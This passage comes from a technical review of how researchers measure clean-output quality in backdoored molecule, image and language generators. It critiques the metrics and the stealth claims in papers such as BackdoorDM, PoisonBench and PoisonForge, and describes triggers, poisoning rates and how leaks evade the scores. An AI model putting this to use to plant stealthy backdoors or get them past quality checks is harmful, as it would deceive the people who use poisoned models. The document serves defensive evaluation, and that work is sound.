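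| Trigger added, molecules unchanged | 0.0 | 15.8 | 50.9 | 33.3 | 32.6 |
| Backdoored, main trigger | 82.0 | 12.5 | 56.8 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| Backdoored, single dot as trigger | 54.8 | 16.1 | 59.6 | 24.3 | 35.8 |
| Ring added, no trigger | 36.4 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 20.1 | 56.0 |

In the model that learned the ring without a trigger, near copies fell from about a third of the outputs to a fifth. As expected from an unwanted fragment, some became misses and others moved into the middle group, which grew from 52.8% to 58.2%. Multiplying similarity by novelty avoids the problem of a shrinking denominator, but this badly damaged model would still have scored higher than before.

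The jump in diversity is too large for the ring alone to explain. If 36.4% of the molecules carry the ring, about 46% of pairs have it in only one molecule. To raise average diversity by 23.3 points, the ring would have to increase the distance within each of those pairs by about 0.5. But adding eight features to a molecule with 40 lowers f by less than a tenth. The altered training data must have changed the model's outputs in other ways too, unless the diversity score does not match its definition.

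The results for the model with a single dot as its trigger fall between those of the main backdoored model and the damaged one. Its similarity is 2.4 points lower than the clean model's, its novelty 9.8 points higher and its diversity 3.1 points higher. These measures shifted in the same directions when the ring had no trigger. The model probably does not fully detect such a small mark, so it learns some of the altered pairs as ordinary ones, which would make the ring appear in some clean outputs.

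Other results fit this explanation. Ye and colleagues tried ten triggers of different lengths. The five shortest had an ASR between 54.8% and 63.5% and novelty of at least 66.6%, while the five longest had an ASR above 81% and novelty of at most 66.3%. Moving the main trigger from the start of the description to the end lowered the ASR from 82.0% to 66.2% and raised novelty from 64.9% to 69.5%. In these tests, less reliable triggers usually came with larger departures from clean behaviour. Counting the sulphur rings in the clean outputs would test the explanation directly, which none of the four scores can do.

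In discussing whether anyone could detect the attack, Ye and colleagues write that the differences in all four scores are less than 5%. For the main PubChem model at the 34% rate, the largest difference is 3.7 percentage points, or 6% of the clean score, so the claim holds for that model only if "5%" means percentage points.

The statement is wrong for the paper as a whole. Similarity on MoMu differs by more than five points at five of the six poisoning rates, and novelty on ChEBI-20 differs by up to 6.7. Six of the ten triggers tested on PubChem change novelty by more than five points. For one of those six, the paper miscalculates the difference between scores of 66.6 and 61.2 as 8.4, but the correct difference of 5.4 is still more than five. Novelty is also 7.8 points higher when the trigger is at a random position in the description and 8.3 points higher when it is at the end. The paper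 labels that experiment ChEBI-20, but the published scores beside its clean model are the ones Zhu and colleagues gave for PubChem.

### A repaired model further from the clean scores

Ye and colleagues also tested a way to disable the backdoor. Their method searches the training data for a piece of text and a piece of molecule that nearly always occur together, then blocks the decoder from using that piece of molecule. On PubChem, this cut the ASR from 82.0% to zero without retraining.

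The repaired model scored 85.6% for similarity, 67.5% for novelty and 38.0% for diversity. Its similarity score is slightly closer to the clean model's than the backdoored model's was, with a gap of 0.7 points compared with 1.2. Its other two scores are further from the clean model's, with gaps of 6.3 points compared with 3.7 for novelty and 5.3 compared with 2.2 for diversity. Ye and colleagues describe this as a mild impact. Anyone who tested for backdoors by measuring closeness to the clean scores would find the repaired model more suspicious than the backdoored one on novelty and diversity.

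It is also odd that the repair changed the clean outputs so much. Forbidding a fragment should matter only when the decoder would otherwise have selected it. Ethylene sulphide is rare, so a backdoored model that behaved normally on clean prompts would almost never have selected it there, and the repair should have barely changed the scores. Instead, novelty rose by another 2.6 points and diversity by another 3.1. This may be variation between runs, since the paper reports averages without their spread. Or the backdoored model may have been selecting ethylene sulphide on some clean prompts, and selected various other fragments once it was forbidden.

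Two other attempts at a repair failed. Further training on clean data changed the ASR by less than one point. Adding random noise to the molecular codes lowered the ASR by more than ten points only when the noise was almost as strong as the codes, and by then the clean scores had moved by more than 20 points. Clean quality is measured here to show how much of it a defence sacrifices. For that purpose, a comparison with the backdoored model is as useful as one with the clean model, because a user who has only the backdoored model wants to know how much quality the repair will take away.

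### Comparing fingerprint distributions

The four scores describe each set of molecules through a few averages. Ye and colleagues supplemented them by comparing the distributions of MACCS fingerprints that the clean and backdoored models produced on clean prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It depends on the order of the distributions because it weights each outcome by its probability under P. Ye and colleagues obtained 0.021 from the backdoored model to the clean one and 0.0131 in the other direction, and concluded that the distributions were highly similar.

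Both numbers are small, but interpreting them requires knowing how much two clean models trained from different random seeds would differ. A divergence of 0.021 would be a clear sign of change if that difference were 0.002, but no evidence of change if it were 0.02. The control models without a working backdoor could have provided this baseline.

The meaning of the figure also depends on how one combines the 166 fingerprint features. Suppose a leak raised the frequency of one feature, such as a three-membered ring, from 1% of clean outputs to 5%. The divergence for that feature alone would be about 0.041. Averaged over all 166 features, with the rest unchanged, it would be about 0.00025. A summary over the whole fingerprint can therefore be tiny even when one feature has become five times as common, and a backdoor that adds a specific fragment would cause this kind of concentrated change.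 Listing the features whose frequencies changed most would be more informative than a single overall number.

### A backdoor whose goal is invalid molecules

A different attack from 2025 targeted discrete graph diffusion models such as DiGress, which start from random atoms and bonds and correct their types step by step until they form a molecule. The attacker interferes with both training and generation. Validity has the opposite role here, because the attacker wants the model to produce invalid molecules once the backdoor is active and high-quality graphs otherwise.

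Validity then measures the attack's success on triggered inputs, where the attacker wants it to be low, and clean quality on clean inputs, where the attacker wants it to be high. Readers can't interpret a validity figure that mixes the two kinds of output, or a low figure that doesn't specify which kind of input produced it.

The success rate also needs a baseline. BadGraph's target ring almost never appears by chance, but models that handle atoms and bonds directly produce invalid molecules even without a backdoor. In the polymer task, more than 62% of DiGress's outputs were already invalid when generated without rule checking. If 65% of triggered outputs were invalid on that task, the backdoor would have had almost no effect. The relevant measure is how far the trigger lowers validity below the same model's usual level, with the same rules for correcting outputs in both cases.

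Invalid outputs are also easy to notice because a routine RDKit check rejects them. A user who accidentally triggered the backdoor would see a sudden run of failures but might not know the cause. But a molecule with BadGraph's added ring can pass the same check and go on to the next stage of drug screening.

Validity is an informative measure of clean quality in discrete graph diffusion because no decoder guarantees it and because this backdoor produces an invalid molecule whenever it goes off by mistake. If that happened in 3% of clean generations, a model with 95% validity would drop to about 92%. The same leak in BadGraph would add a sulphur ring to 3% of clean outputs and leave validity at 100%. Novelty could miss the leak in the discrete model, though, if the tester counted only valid molecules, because the invalid outputs would be excluded from both the numerator and the denominator.

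## Image metrics: distribution, prompt match and paired change

Pictures have no equivalent of RDKit's validity check for molecules, so researchers score image generators with other neural networks. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, Inception Score uses the generated pictures alone, and CLIP score compares each picture with its prompt. LPIPS compares the pictures that a backdoored model and its clean counterpart make from the same prompt and noise, so it is the only one of the four that directly measures how much the two models' outputs differ.

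### FID and Inception Score

Both scores come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID. The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones, usually 10,000 or more of each.
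2. Pass every picture through Inception, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and record 2,048 numbers (features) from a late layer.
3. For each set, calculate the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the extent to which each pair varies together.
4. Treat each set as a multivariate normal distribution and calculate the distance between the two:

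FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½).

In the formula, r marks the real set, g marks the generated set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the real set, and mean 10.5 and standard deviation 1.5 in the generated set, the FID is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same means and covariances.

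Heusel and colleagues tested FID by degrading sets of images by increasing amounts. They added noise, blur, swirls and black rectangles, and mixed ImageNet photographs into a set of celebrity faces. FID rose steadily each time. The rectangles resemble the effect of a backdoor that stamps a patch on clean outputs, and the ImageNet photographs resemble the effect of one that occasionally produces the wrong image. FID can therefore detect both effects if they are common enough, though it dilutes changes that affect few images.

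FID doesn't use the prompts, so it might barely worsen if a model drew realistic cows for every horse prompt. It also measures each model's distance from the real pictures, not the distance between the models. In the one-feature example, a clean model with a mean of 9.5 and a backdoored model with a mean of 10.5 have the same FID if their standard deviations match, because both means are equally far from the real mean of 10. The covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, and estimating them from a small sample raises the score, so a fair comparison needs equally large sets and the same real pictures.

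Inception Score is a year older. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, first asked online workers to tell generated pictures from real ones, but the results changed drastically once the workers received feedback on their mistakes. The automatic alternative uses Inception's final output, a probability for each ImageNet class. For a recognisable picture x, most of the probability p(y|x) should fall on one class y. Across a varied set of pictures, the average p(y) should be spread over many classes. The score combines the two requirements through the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

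IS = exp(average over x of D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))).

The Inception Score is 10 if the classifier is certain about every picture and the pictures fall evenly into ten classes, and 1 if they all fall into one class. Salimans and colleagues advised using about 50,000 pictures because part of the score measures diversity.

The Inception Score doesn't compare generated pictures with real ones, which Heusel and colleagues considered its main drawback. A generator could get the highest possible score by repeating one perfect picture for each class. The classifier would still label a burger with a logo on it as a burger, so the leak from the fast-food example would barely change the score. The classes also have to suit the data. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports low Inception Scores on photographs of house numbers, since digits are mostly absent from ImageNet,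 and uses a separate digit classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Early results on GANs

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, presented the first backdoor attack on GANs and used FID to test clean quality. The backdoored GANs had an FID 0.8% worse than clean GANs on MNIST, 1.25% better on CIFAR-10 and just over 2% better on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. In another test, the trigger made a CIFAR-10 generator produce handwritten digits. The generator's FID on clean inputs was 8.7, 1.6% higher than the clean model's.

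That 1.6% difference is too small to attribute to the backdoor. The CIFAR-10 model in the main test also had an FID of 8.7, which Salem and colleagues describe as 1.25% better than a clean GAN. These percentages imply a clean FID of about 8.8 in the main test and 8.6 in the other comparison. Even allowing for rounding, the two clean figures differ by at least 0.14, which is as large as the 1.6% difference.

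The choice of target also affected what FID could detect. In the main tests, the triggered outputs came from some of the same classes as the ordinary ones, such as the digits 0 to 4. If triggered outputs had leaked into clean generation, they would only have added more realistic digits from those classes. Digits leaking into a set of CIFAR-10 photographs would be much easier to detect.

Rawat and colleagues repeated the BAAAN attack a year later and compared it with three attacks of their own. TrAIL trains a backdoored generator from scratch, ReD retrains a clean generator that has already been trained, and ReX adds new units to a clean generator without changing its original weights. Besides FID and Inception Score, they measured "expected distortion", the squared difference between the clean and backdoored models' outputs for the same random vector, averaged over many vectors. Results for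 their own attacks are averages over five triggers.

| Data | Model | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) | Expected distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | 7.676 | 2.524 | 0 |
| | BAAAN | 9.712 | 2.398 | – |
| | TrAIL | 7.878 | 2.412 | – |
| | ReD | 7.040 | 2.507 | 0.110 |
| | ReX | 6.984 | 2.492 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 51.425 | 5.081 | 0 |
| | BAAAN | 54.311 | 4.981 | – |
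| | TrAIL | 53.561 | 5.117 | – |
| | ReD | 51.524 | 5.094 | 1.313 |
| | ReX | 51.625 | 5.054 | 0.0028 |

Here, BAAAN's FID on MNIST is 27% higher than the clean model's, compared with 0.8% higher in the original paper. The clean CIFAR-10 generator has an FID of 51, while Salem and colleagues' clean generator scored below 9. The two teams used different generator designs, so neither the raw scores nor the percentage changes can be compared between the papers.

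An attack can also improve one metric while worsening another. ReD and ReX improved the FID on MNIST but worsened the Inception Score, and TrAIL did the reverse on CIFAR-10.

The last column shows a difference that the other two do not. On CIFAR-10, ReD and ReX have FIDs within about 0.1 of each other, but ReD's expected distortion is roughly 470 times as large. ReD's change is still probably invisible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a total squared difference of 1.313 is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.02 per value, on a scale one or two units wide.

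The dashes mark cases where paired metrics don't apply. Two GANs trained separately turn the same random vector into unrelated pictures, so the distance between those pictures doesn't measure the backdoor's effect. A paired comparison makes sense only if the backdoored model was made by modifying the clean one.

### CLIP score and LPIPS

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, that learned from captioned images to give matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. For clean prompts, Lin and colleagues define the score as

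CLIP score = cos(CLIP(picture), CLIP(prompt)),

the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Papers usually multiply it by 100. The calculation needs prompts but no real pictures, and it can single out individual mismatches, which is why some researchers also use it as a detector.

The CLIP score mainly measures how well an image matches its prompt. Two sharp pictures of a horse in a field can score the same even if one has a company's logo on the fence, because the prompt doesn't mention the fence. The score also doesn't measure variety, so a model that drew the same horse every time could keep its average. Scores depend on the version of CLIP, so testers have to score the clean model with the same version for comparison.

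LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares paired pictures by their features instead of their colour values. Colour values can mislead because shifting a picture by one pixel can change many of them while leaving it looking the same (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*). LPIPS passes both pictures through a trained network, takes the squared differences between their features at several layers, weights them to agree with human judgements of similarity, and averages over the area of the picture, so identical pictures score zero.

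The test requires access to both the clean and the backdoored model. Its score doesn't distinguish improvement from degradation, since a sharper picture and a blurrier one can be equally far from the original. Because the score averages over the whole picture, a small logo in a corner adds little to it.

### BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues' benchmark, BackdoorDM, applies these metrics to nine published attacks on diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps. The attacks are BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, InviBackdoor, VillanDiffusion, BiBadDiff, RickRolling, BadT2I, PaaS and EvilEdit. Depending on the attack, the trigger produces a fixed image, a patch, a different object or a different style. Lin and colleagues also adapted existing attacks so that the trigger adds an object, but they show only example results.

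For generators without prompts, FID is the only clean-quality metric. For most of the text-to-image attacks, the metrics also include CLIP score, LPIPS and "accuracy", the extent to which clean outputs show the right content. One version of accuracy uses an image classifier to check the main object. The other asks GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, yes-or-no questions based on the prompt, such as whether the picture contains three dogs. FID and LPIPS use 10,000 generated images, and CLIP score uses 1,000 prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

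The object-replacement test uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the trigger should turn a dog into a cat. PaaS appears twice because it has two versions, Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. The ASR and accuracy below are percentages from GPT-4o.

| Attack | ASR | FID | CLIP score | Accuracy | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8 | 19.25 | 27.02 | 83.4 | 0.1745 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 17.95 | 27.30 | 83.9 | 0.2133 |
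| Textual Inversion | 88.7 | 18.44 | 27.36 | 84.3 | 0.0055 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 38.25 | 24.37 | 70.9 | 0.5877 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 17.67 | 27.32 | 83.0 | 0.1783 |

DreamBooth ranks last on all four clean-quality metrics, but the order of the other methods varies by metric. EvilEdit has the best FID, while Textual Inversion has the best CLIP score, accuracy and LPIPS. On the classifier's version of accuracy, BadT2I ranks first at 54.0%. EvilEdit and Textual Inversion differ by only 0.77 in FID and 0.04 in CLIP score, but EvilEdit's LPIPS is 32 times as large.

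The table has no row for the clean model, so the FIDs alone can't show whether any attack reduced quality. The Textual Inversion row is a good substitute, because the technique teaches the model a new word without changing the network's weights. A prompt without that word should therefore produce almost exactly the clean model's picture, and the LPIPS of 0.0055 confirms this. The row's other scores give estimates for the clean model: an FID of about 18.4, a CLIP score of about 27.4 and an accuracy of about 84%.

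By that standard, EvilEdit and BadT2I slightly improved the FID and RickRolling slightly worsened it. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) did measure a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 and also found an improvement for EvilEdit, whose FID was 18.96 against 19.7 for the clean model. The estimate also explains why the classifier's accuracy is below 55% for every attack. Textual Inversion scores only 51.7% on the classifier, so the low figures probably reflect a strict test rather than damage from the backdoors.

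The missing clean row is a bigger problem for attacks that produce a fixed image on generators without prompts, because none of them leaves the model almost unchanged. Their FIDs on CIFAR-10 range from 13.50 for VillanDiffusion to 58.19 for InviBackdoor. InviBackdoor, which best hides its trigger in the input, has by far the worst clean outputs.

FID can rise when a backdoor takes up more of the training. As Lin and colleagues raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 90%, BadDiffusion's FID rose from 18.21 to 26.54 and VillanDiffusion's from 13.50 to 21.36. TrojDiff's stayed between 19.2 and 19.9, possibly because it adds poisoned examples to the dataset instead of altering existing ones. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2024), in *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?*, found a similar rise in models that generate a picture in one step. When 40% of the training time went to the backdoor, the FID between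 50,000 generated pictures and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures increased by about 20%, which they called a significant drop in quality.

### Different pictures of the same quality

LPIPS can detect a change that FID misses because FID doesn't account for which input produced each picture. Suppose a backdoored model makes the same 10,000 pictures as the clean model but from different inputs. The two sets are identical, so their FIDs are too. Whether users are worse off depends on how the pictures were reassigned. The table gives the expected effect of four hypothetical changes to clean outputs.

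| Change | FID | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures move between seeds of the same prompt | None | None | Large |
| Pictures move between different prompts | None | Falls | Large |
| Each prompt always gives one picture, whatever the seed | None, if the test draws one picture per prompt | None | Large |
| A small logo appears on every burger | Small | Small | Small |

In the first row, a user who asks for a horse gets a different horse of the same quality, although LPIPS may be as high as it is between two unrelated draws. The next two rows describe real losses, with LPIPS values similar to the first row's. The logo row is the only one in which the backdoor has leaked into clean output, and all three metrics barely change.

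BackdoorDM reports a case in which LPIPS does not reflect the loss of quality. BiBadDiff, which stamps a patch on its pictures, moved the model slightly less far from the clean one than DreamBooth did, with an LPIPS of 0.5375 against 0.5877. But it did far more damage. Its FID is 105.20 against DreamBooth's 38.25, its CLIP score is 13.87 against 24.37, and GPT-4o found only 19% of the requested details in its clean outputs, against 71%.

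A tester can make LPIPS easier to interpret by also measuring it between two clean pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. If LPIPS between the backdoored and clean models' paired pictures reaches this value, the pairs are no more alike than pictures from different seeds, and the tester needs other metrics to find out whether quality has also changed. A value near zero across a large set of clean prompts is more informative, because the paired pictures are then almost identical and average quality on those prompts can hardly have changed.

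### Stable Diffusion 3

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, which convert a prompt into numbers for the image generator: two CLIP encoders and a much larger one called T5-XXL. Chen, Jeong and colleagues published the first systematic study of backdoors in these encoders. They altered every combination of encoders for each of four attacks, which replaced the whole scene, an object, the style or an action. This produced 28 variants, though not all worked. Replacing the whole scene, for example, succeeded 98% of the time with all three encoders altered but only 70% with just the two CLIP encoders altered.

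The clean model had a CLIP score of 15.03 on clean prompts. Chen, Jeong and colleagues report a range of 13.8 to 15.8 for the backdoored models, although the lowest value in their table is 14.44. They conclude that the backdoors did not affect utility. Of the 28 backdoored models, 16 scored above the clean model and 12 below, which is about what chance would produce.

The test was unlikely to detect a small loss in quality, because the clean CLIP score is averaged over only 50 captions. If scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of three points, that average has a standard error of about 0.4, and a real loss of half a point would not stand out from sampling noise.

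The clean score is also strangely low. The same study's clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 15.20, whereas Lin and colleagues' backdoored versions of that model mostly scored between 24 and 27. Only BiBadDiff, which mostly ignored its prompts, scored near 15. Different versions of CLIP could explain a gap between papers, but the study's own scores show a similar gap. When its whole-scene attack succeeded, the pictures scored about 30 against the attacker's target prompt, twice what clean pictures scored against their own captions. The test may have compared clean pictures with the wrong captions, in which case the score would stay low and stable whatever the backdoor did. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its clean CLIP scores are weak evidence for or against degradation.

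FID, calculated from 10,000 captions, gives a clearer result. It was 24.46 for the clean model and 24.34 to 26.04 for the backdoored ones, with 27 of the 28 variants above the clean value. As with BadGraph, an unusually low clean score could produce this pattern, but comparing the backdoored models with each other avoids that problem. All 16 variants with an altered T5-XXL, the largest encoder, had an FID of at least 24.90, and ten of the other 12 were below that. Altering T5-XXL therefore probably makes clean pictures slightly less like real photographs. The largest increase is 1.58, or 6%, and the study doesn't set a standard for whether that is negligible.

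### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Two generators can have similar FIDs even though one produces realistic pictures with little variety and the other produces varied pictures with visible flaws. Researchers therefore also measure fidelity (how realistic the generated pictures are) and diversity (how much of the variety in the real pictures they reproduce) separately.

Naeem and colleagues compare four such metrics, all of which represent each picture as a point in a space of network features. The method draws a sphere around each real picture, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour.

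- Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie inside at least one of these spheres.
- Density is the average number of these spheres that contain a generated picture, divided by k.
- Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated picture.
- Recall reverses the roles. It draws the spheres around generated pictures and gives the share of real pictures that lie inside at least one.

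Precision and density measure fidelity, while recall and coverage measure diversity. Density can exceed 1 because a generated image in a crowded region may lie inside more than k spheres.

A perfect generator doesn't necessarily score 1. When Naeem and colleagues drew the "real" and "generated" points from the same 64-dimensional normal distribution, precision was 0.68, recall 0.67, density 1.06 and coverage 0.97. They also derived the coverage expected from a perfect match, which for large samples of equal size approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5.

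A backdoor that spoils some clean outputs could raise recall and so appear to improve diversity, just as an unwanted fragment can raise a molecule's novelty. An odd picture lies far from its neighbours, so its sphere is large and takes in many real pictures. When Naeem and colleagues added a generator's most distorted pictures to a set of better ones, recall rose by more than 11% for a face generator and more than 15% for a bedroom generator, while coverage rose by less than 2% for both.

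Scores depend on the network used to extract image features as well as on the metric's formula. For generated digits that looked good, density was 0.047 with a network trained on ImageNet and 0.491 with an untrained network with random weights. Naeem and colleagues recommend random networks for data very unlike ImageNet photographs. The same concern applies to the FIDs for MNIST in the early GAN papers.

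In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran simple tests on six fidelity metrics and six diversity metrics, including these four, using artificial data for which the right answer was known. Every metric failed many of the tests. They argue that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, in answer to the possible objection that artificial data are unrealistic. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be useful to someone who knows its faults.

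Some of the faults matter little when the tester compares two nearly identical models. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, partly because the scores lack clear upper and lower limits. Density, for example, reached about 200 in some tests. But a clean-quality comparison requires only the change in score, and a bias that affects both models equally cancels out. All 12 metrics also depended on sample size, many of them even at around 10,000 points, but using equal sample sizes and the same real pictures for both models removes most of the problem.

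An insensitive metric makes two different models look alike, so comparing their scores does not cancel the error. In one test, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and matched in many others, and none of the 12 metrics responded properly. Most of them use distances that sum the differences over every dimension, so random variation in the matching dimensions hides the change in the other one. With 4,096 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random points averages 8,192 and typically varies by about 180. Moving one feature by six standard deviations adds only 36 to that average.

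A backdoor that leaks one specific object or mark into clean pictures could produce this kind of change. The two metrics that came closest to passing start by running the data through a network trained on the real examples, which can make the unusual dimension stand out. A more direct way to check for a suspected leak is to train a classifier to recognise the attacker's target and count how often the target appears in clean outputs from both models. This adds little work because researchers already use such classifiers to measure the ASR, but it requires knowing or suspecting what the target is.

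## Text metrics: reference overlap, perplexity, benchmarks and spillover

Spillover is the appearance of the attacker's content where it should not be, such as a brand name in an answer to a prompt without the trigger. It is easier to count in text than in pictures, because a program can search for a word or phrase. A low spillover rate doesn't show that the answers are good, since a model that wrote only gibberish would have no spillover. Researchers therefore also measure word overlap with a reference text, perplexity, accuracy on benchmarks, or response quality as rated by a judge.

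### A false sentence with good scores

Word-overlap metrics suit tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the test data include a reference answer written by a person. If the output has a words, the reference has b, and they share c, the usual form of ROUGE-1 is 2c / (a + b). ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

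Suppose the reference is "Children under two should not take this medicine".

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children under two should take this medicine | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Do not give this medicine to toddlers | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 |

The first output gives dangerous advice and scores far higher than the second, which is a fair paraphrase.

Perplexity doesn't need a reference answer. A language model reads a text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words,

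perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(word | earlier words)).

If every token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The false sentence about the medicine is ordinary English, so its perplexity would be low too.

Testers use perplexity in two ways. Some measure how well the model under test predicts human-written text, which involves none of the model's own outputs. Others score the model's generated text for fluency. Neither method checks whether a statement is true.

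### Metrics for poisoned text generators in 2023

Most early work on backdoors in language models concerned classifiers. *Forcing Generative Models to Degenerate Ones* (Jiang, Kadhe and colleagues, 2023) found only two earlier studies of attacks on text generation, one of which used BLEU as its only metric. It proposed separate measures of attack success and stealth. It measured stealth with ROUGE on clean inputs for summaries, perplexity on clean test text for text completion, and a new spillover score, Clean Target Match.

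The triggers were sentences about Mars, and the attacker's text was a medical passage containing 12 chosen phrases. Clean Target Match is the average share of those phrases that appear in the model's outputs for clean inputs. A score of 0.045 could come from the whole passage appearing in 4.5% of outputs or from a single phrase appearing in about half of them, and users would notice these two failures differently.

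Jiang and colleagues tested two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, and concluded that the attacks reduced clean performance only marginally. On XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries, poisoning 1% of the data lowered T5-small's ROUGE-1 by about 9%, from 0.326 to 0.298, and its ROUGE-2 by about 16%, from 0.102 to 0.086. The standard deviation of ROUGE-1 over three runs was below 0.001, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the ROUGE-1 drop.

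The backdoor may not explain the loss either. Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 10% lowered ROUGE-1 by only another 0.0015. Jiang and colleagues also tried prefix-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, this attack failed almost completely, yet ROUGE-1 still fell from 0.271 to 0.260. With 5% poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly every time and ROUGE-1 was 0.261. The loss was about the same whether or not the backdoor worked. Some other difference between the clean and poisoned training runs could be responsible, or even a few altered examples may be enough.

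Perplexity was less sensitive than ROUGE. In one test of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Clean Target Match rose from almost zero to 0.045, while clean perplexity rose only from 25.54 to 25.60. The attacker's phrases were appearing in clean outputs, but the perplexity test used human-written text, so it could hardly detect them.

Jiang and colleagues also calculated the perplexity of clean inputs with the attacker's passage added at the end. In GPT-2 with all its weights fine-tuned on data that was 1% poisoned, this perplexity fell from 33.5 to 13.0. The model had learned the passage, but the attacker's phrases appeared in almost none of its outputs, with or without the trigger. Low perplexity on this test is weak evidence of spillover, because a model that has memorised a passage can predict most of it from the first few words. The probability of those first words after a clean input would better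 indicate whether the model will ever begin the passage.

### PoisonBench and changes below 2%

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 language models with poisoned preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The attacks used a trigger. In one kind, the trigger should make the model mention a particular name, such as Tesla or Starbucks. In the other, it should make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues define a stealthiness score as

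SS = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|.

For the first kind of attack, f is the share of answers that mention the name. For the second, f is the average rating that a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) gives for the quality the attack targets. Fu and colleagues multiply the score by 100 and report that models generally changed by less than 2% without the trigger.

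In the name-mention tests, the average change in mention rate without the trigger was below two points for 19 of the 22 models. The largest exception was Llama-2-13b, which averaged 7.2 points overall and 16.2 points for Starbucks. The Starbucks change was almost certainly a rise, since a fall that large would be possible only if the clean model mentioned Starbucks in at least 16% of its answers. With the trigger, the poisoned model mentioned Starbucks 25.2 points more often than the clean model did, so about two-thirds of the attack's effect seems to have appeared without the trigger.

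The second kind of attack also changed scores by at most two points on average for every model in the main tests. But when Fu and colleagues repeated it on another dataset with Llama-2-7b, helpfulness without the trigger changed by 8.5 to 21.4 points, depending on the training algorithm.

The name-mention version of SS measures only spillover, so a model whose answers became muddled or false would keep a perfect score as long as it mentioned Starbucks as often as before. A failed attack also gets a high score. Yi-1.5-9b scored 99.4 on average, but the trigger raised its rate of mentioning the target names by only 0.67 points.

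A language model acting as a judge can assess more of the answer. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to compare answers with the preferred ones in the dataset and recorded how often the tested model's answer won. This could catch the false sentence about the medicine if the judge knows the right advice. One attack on Qwen-1.5-14b cut its win rate for helpfulness from 58% to 26%, while an attack on Phi-2 raised that model's from 63% to 75%. But these win rates are for prompts that contain the trigger, so they measure the attack's side effects when it is active. Measuring clean quality would require the same comparison on clean prompts.

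### PoisonForge

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied an attack without a separate trigger. The attacker adds a few altered examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title, to the training data, and the trained model then includes a chosen year, animal, place or name in its poems. Any request for a poem can set this off, so the attack is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. Clean inputs are requests for other tasks, on which the model should behave normally.

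Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set had 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 benign ones from 20 tasks. For the poem task, they compared 16 versions of the attack on each model. The chosen content appeared in 38.8% of poems on average, and for 11 of the 12 models, the rate exceeded 70% with at least one version.

To measure spillover, they searched for the same content in 500 outputs from 50 other tasks. They measured general ability with three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short passage) and ARC-Challenge (difficult school science questions). Across the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, the average absolute change in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point. The largest change was a 3.4-point rise for Qwen-2-14B on ARC-Challenge.

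The paper's abstract and conclusion describe smaller effects than its detailed results do.

| Measure | Summary claim | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Below 0.5% | Average of 0.47%, but 0.74% for Yi-1.5-9B, 1.33% for Mistral-7B and 1.38% for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Benchmark accuracy | Falls by at most 1 point | Seven falls of more than 1 point, the largest being 2.4 |

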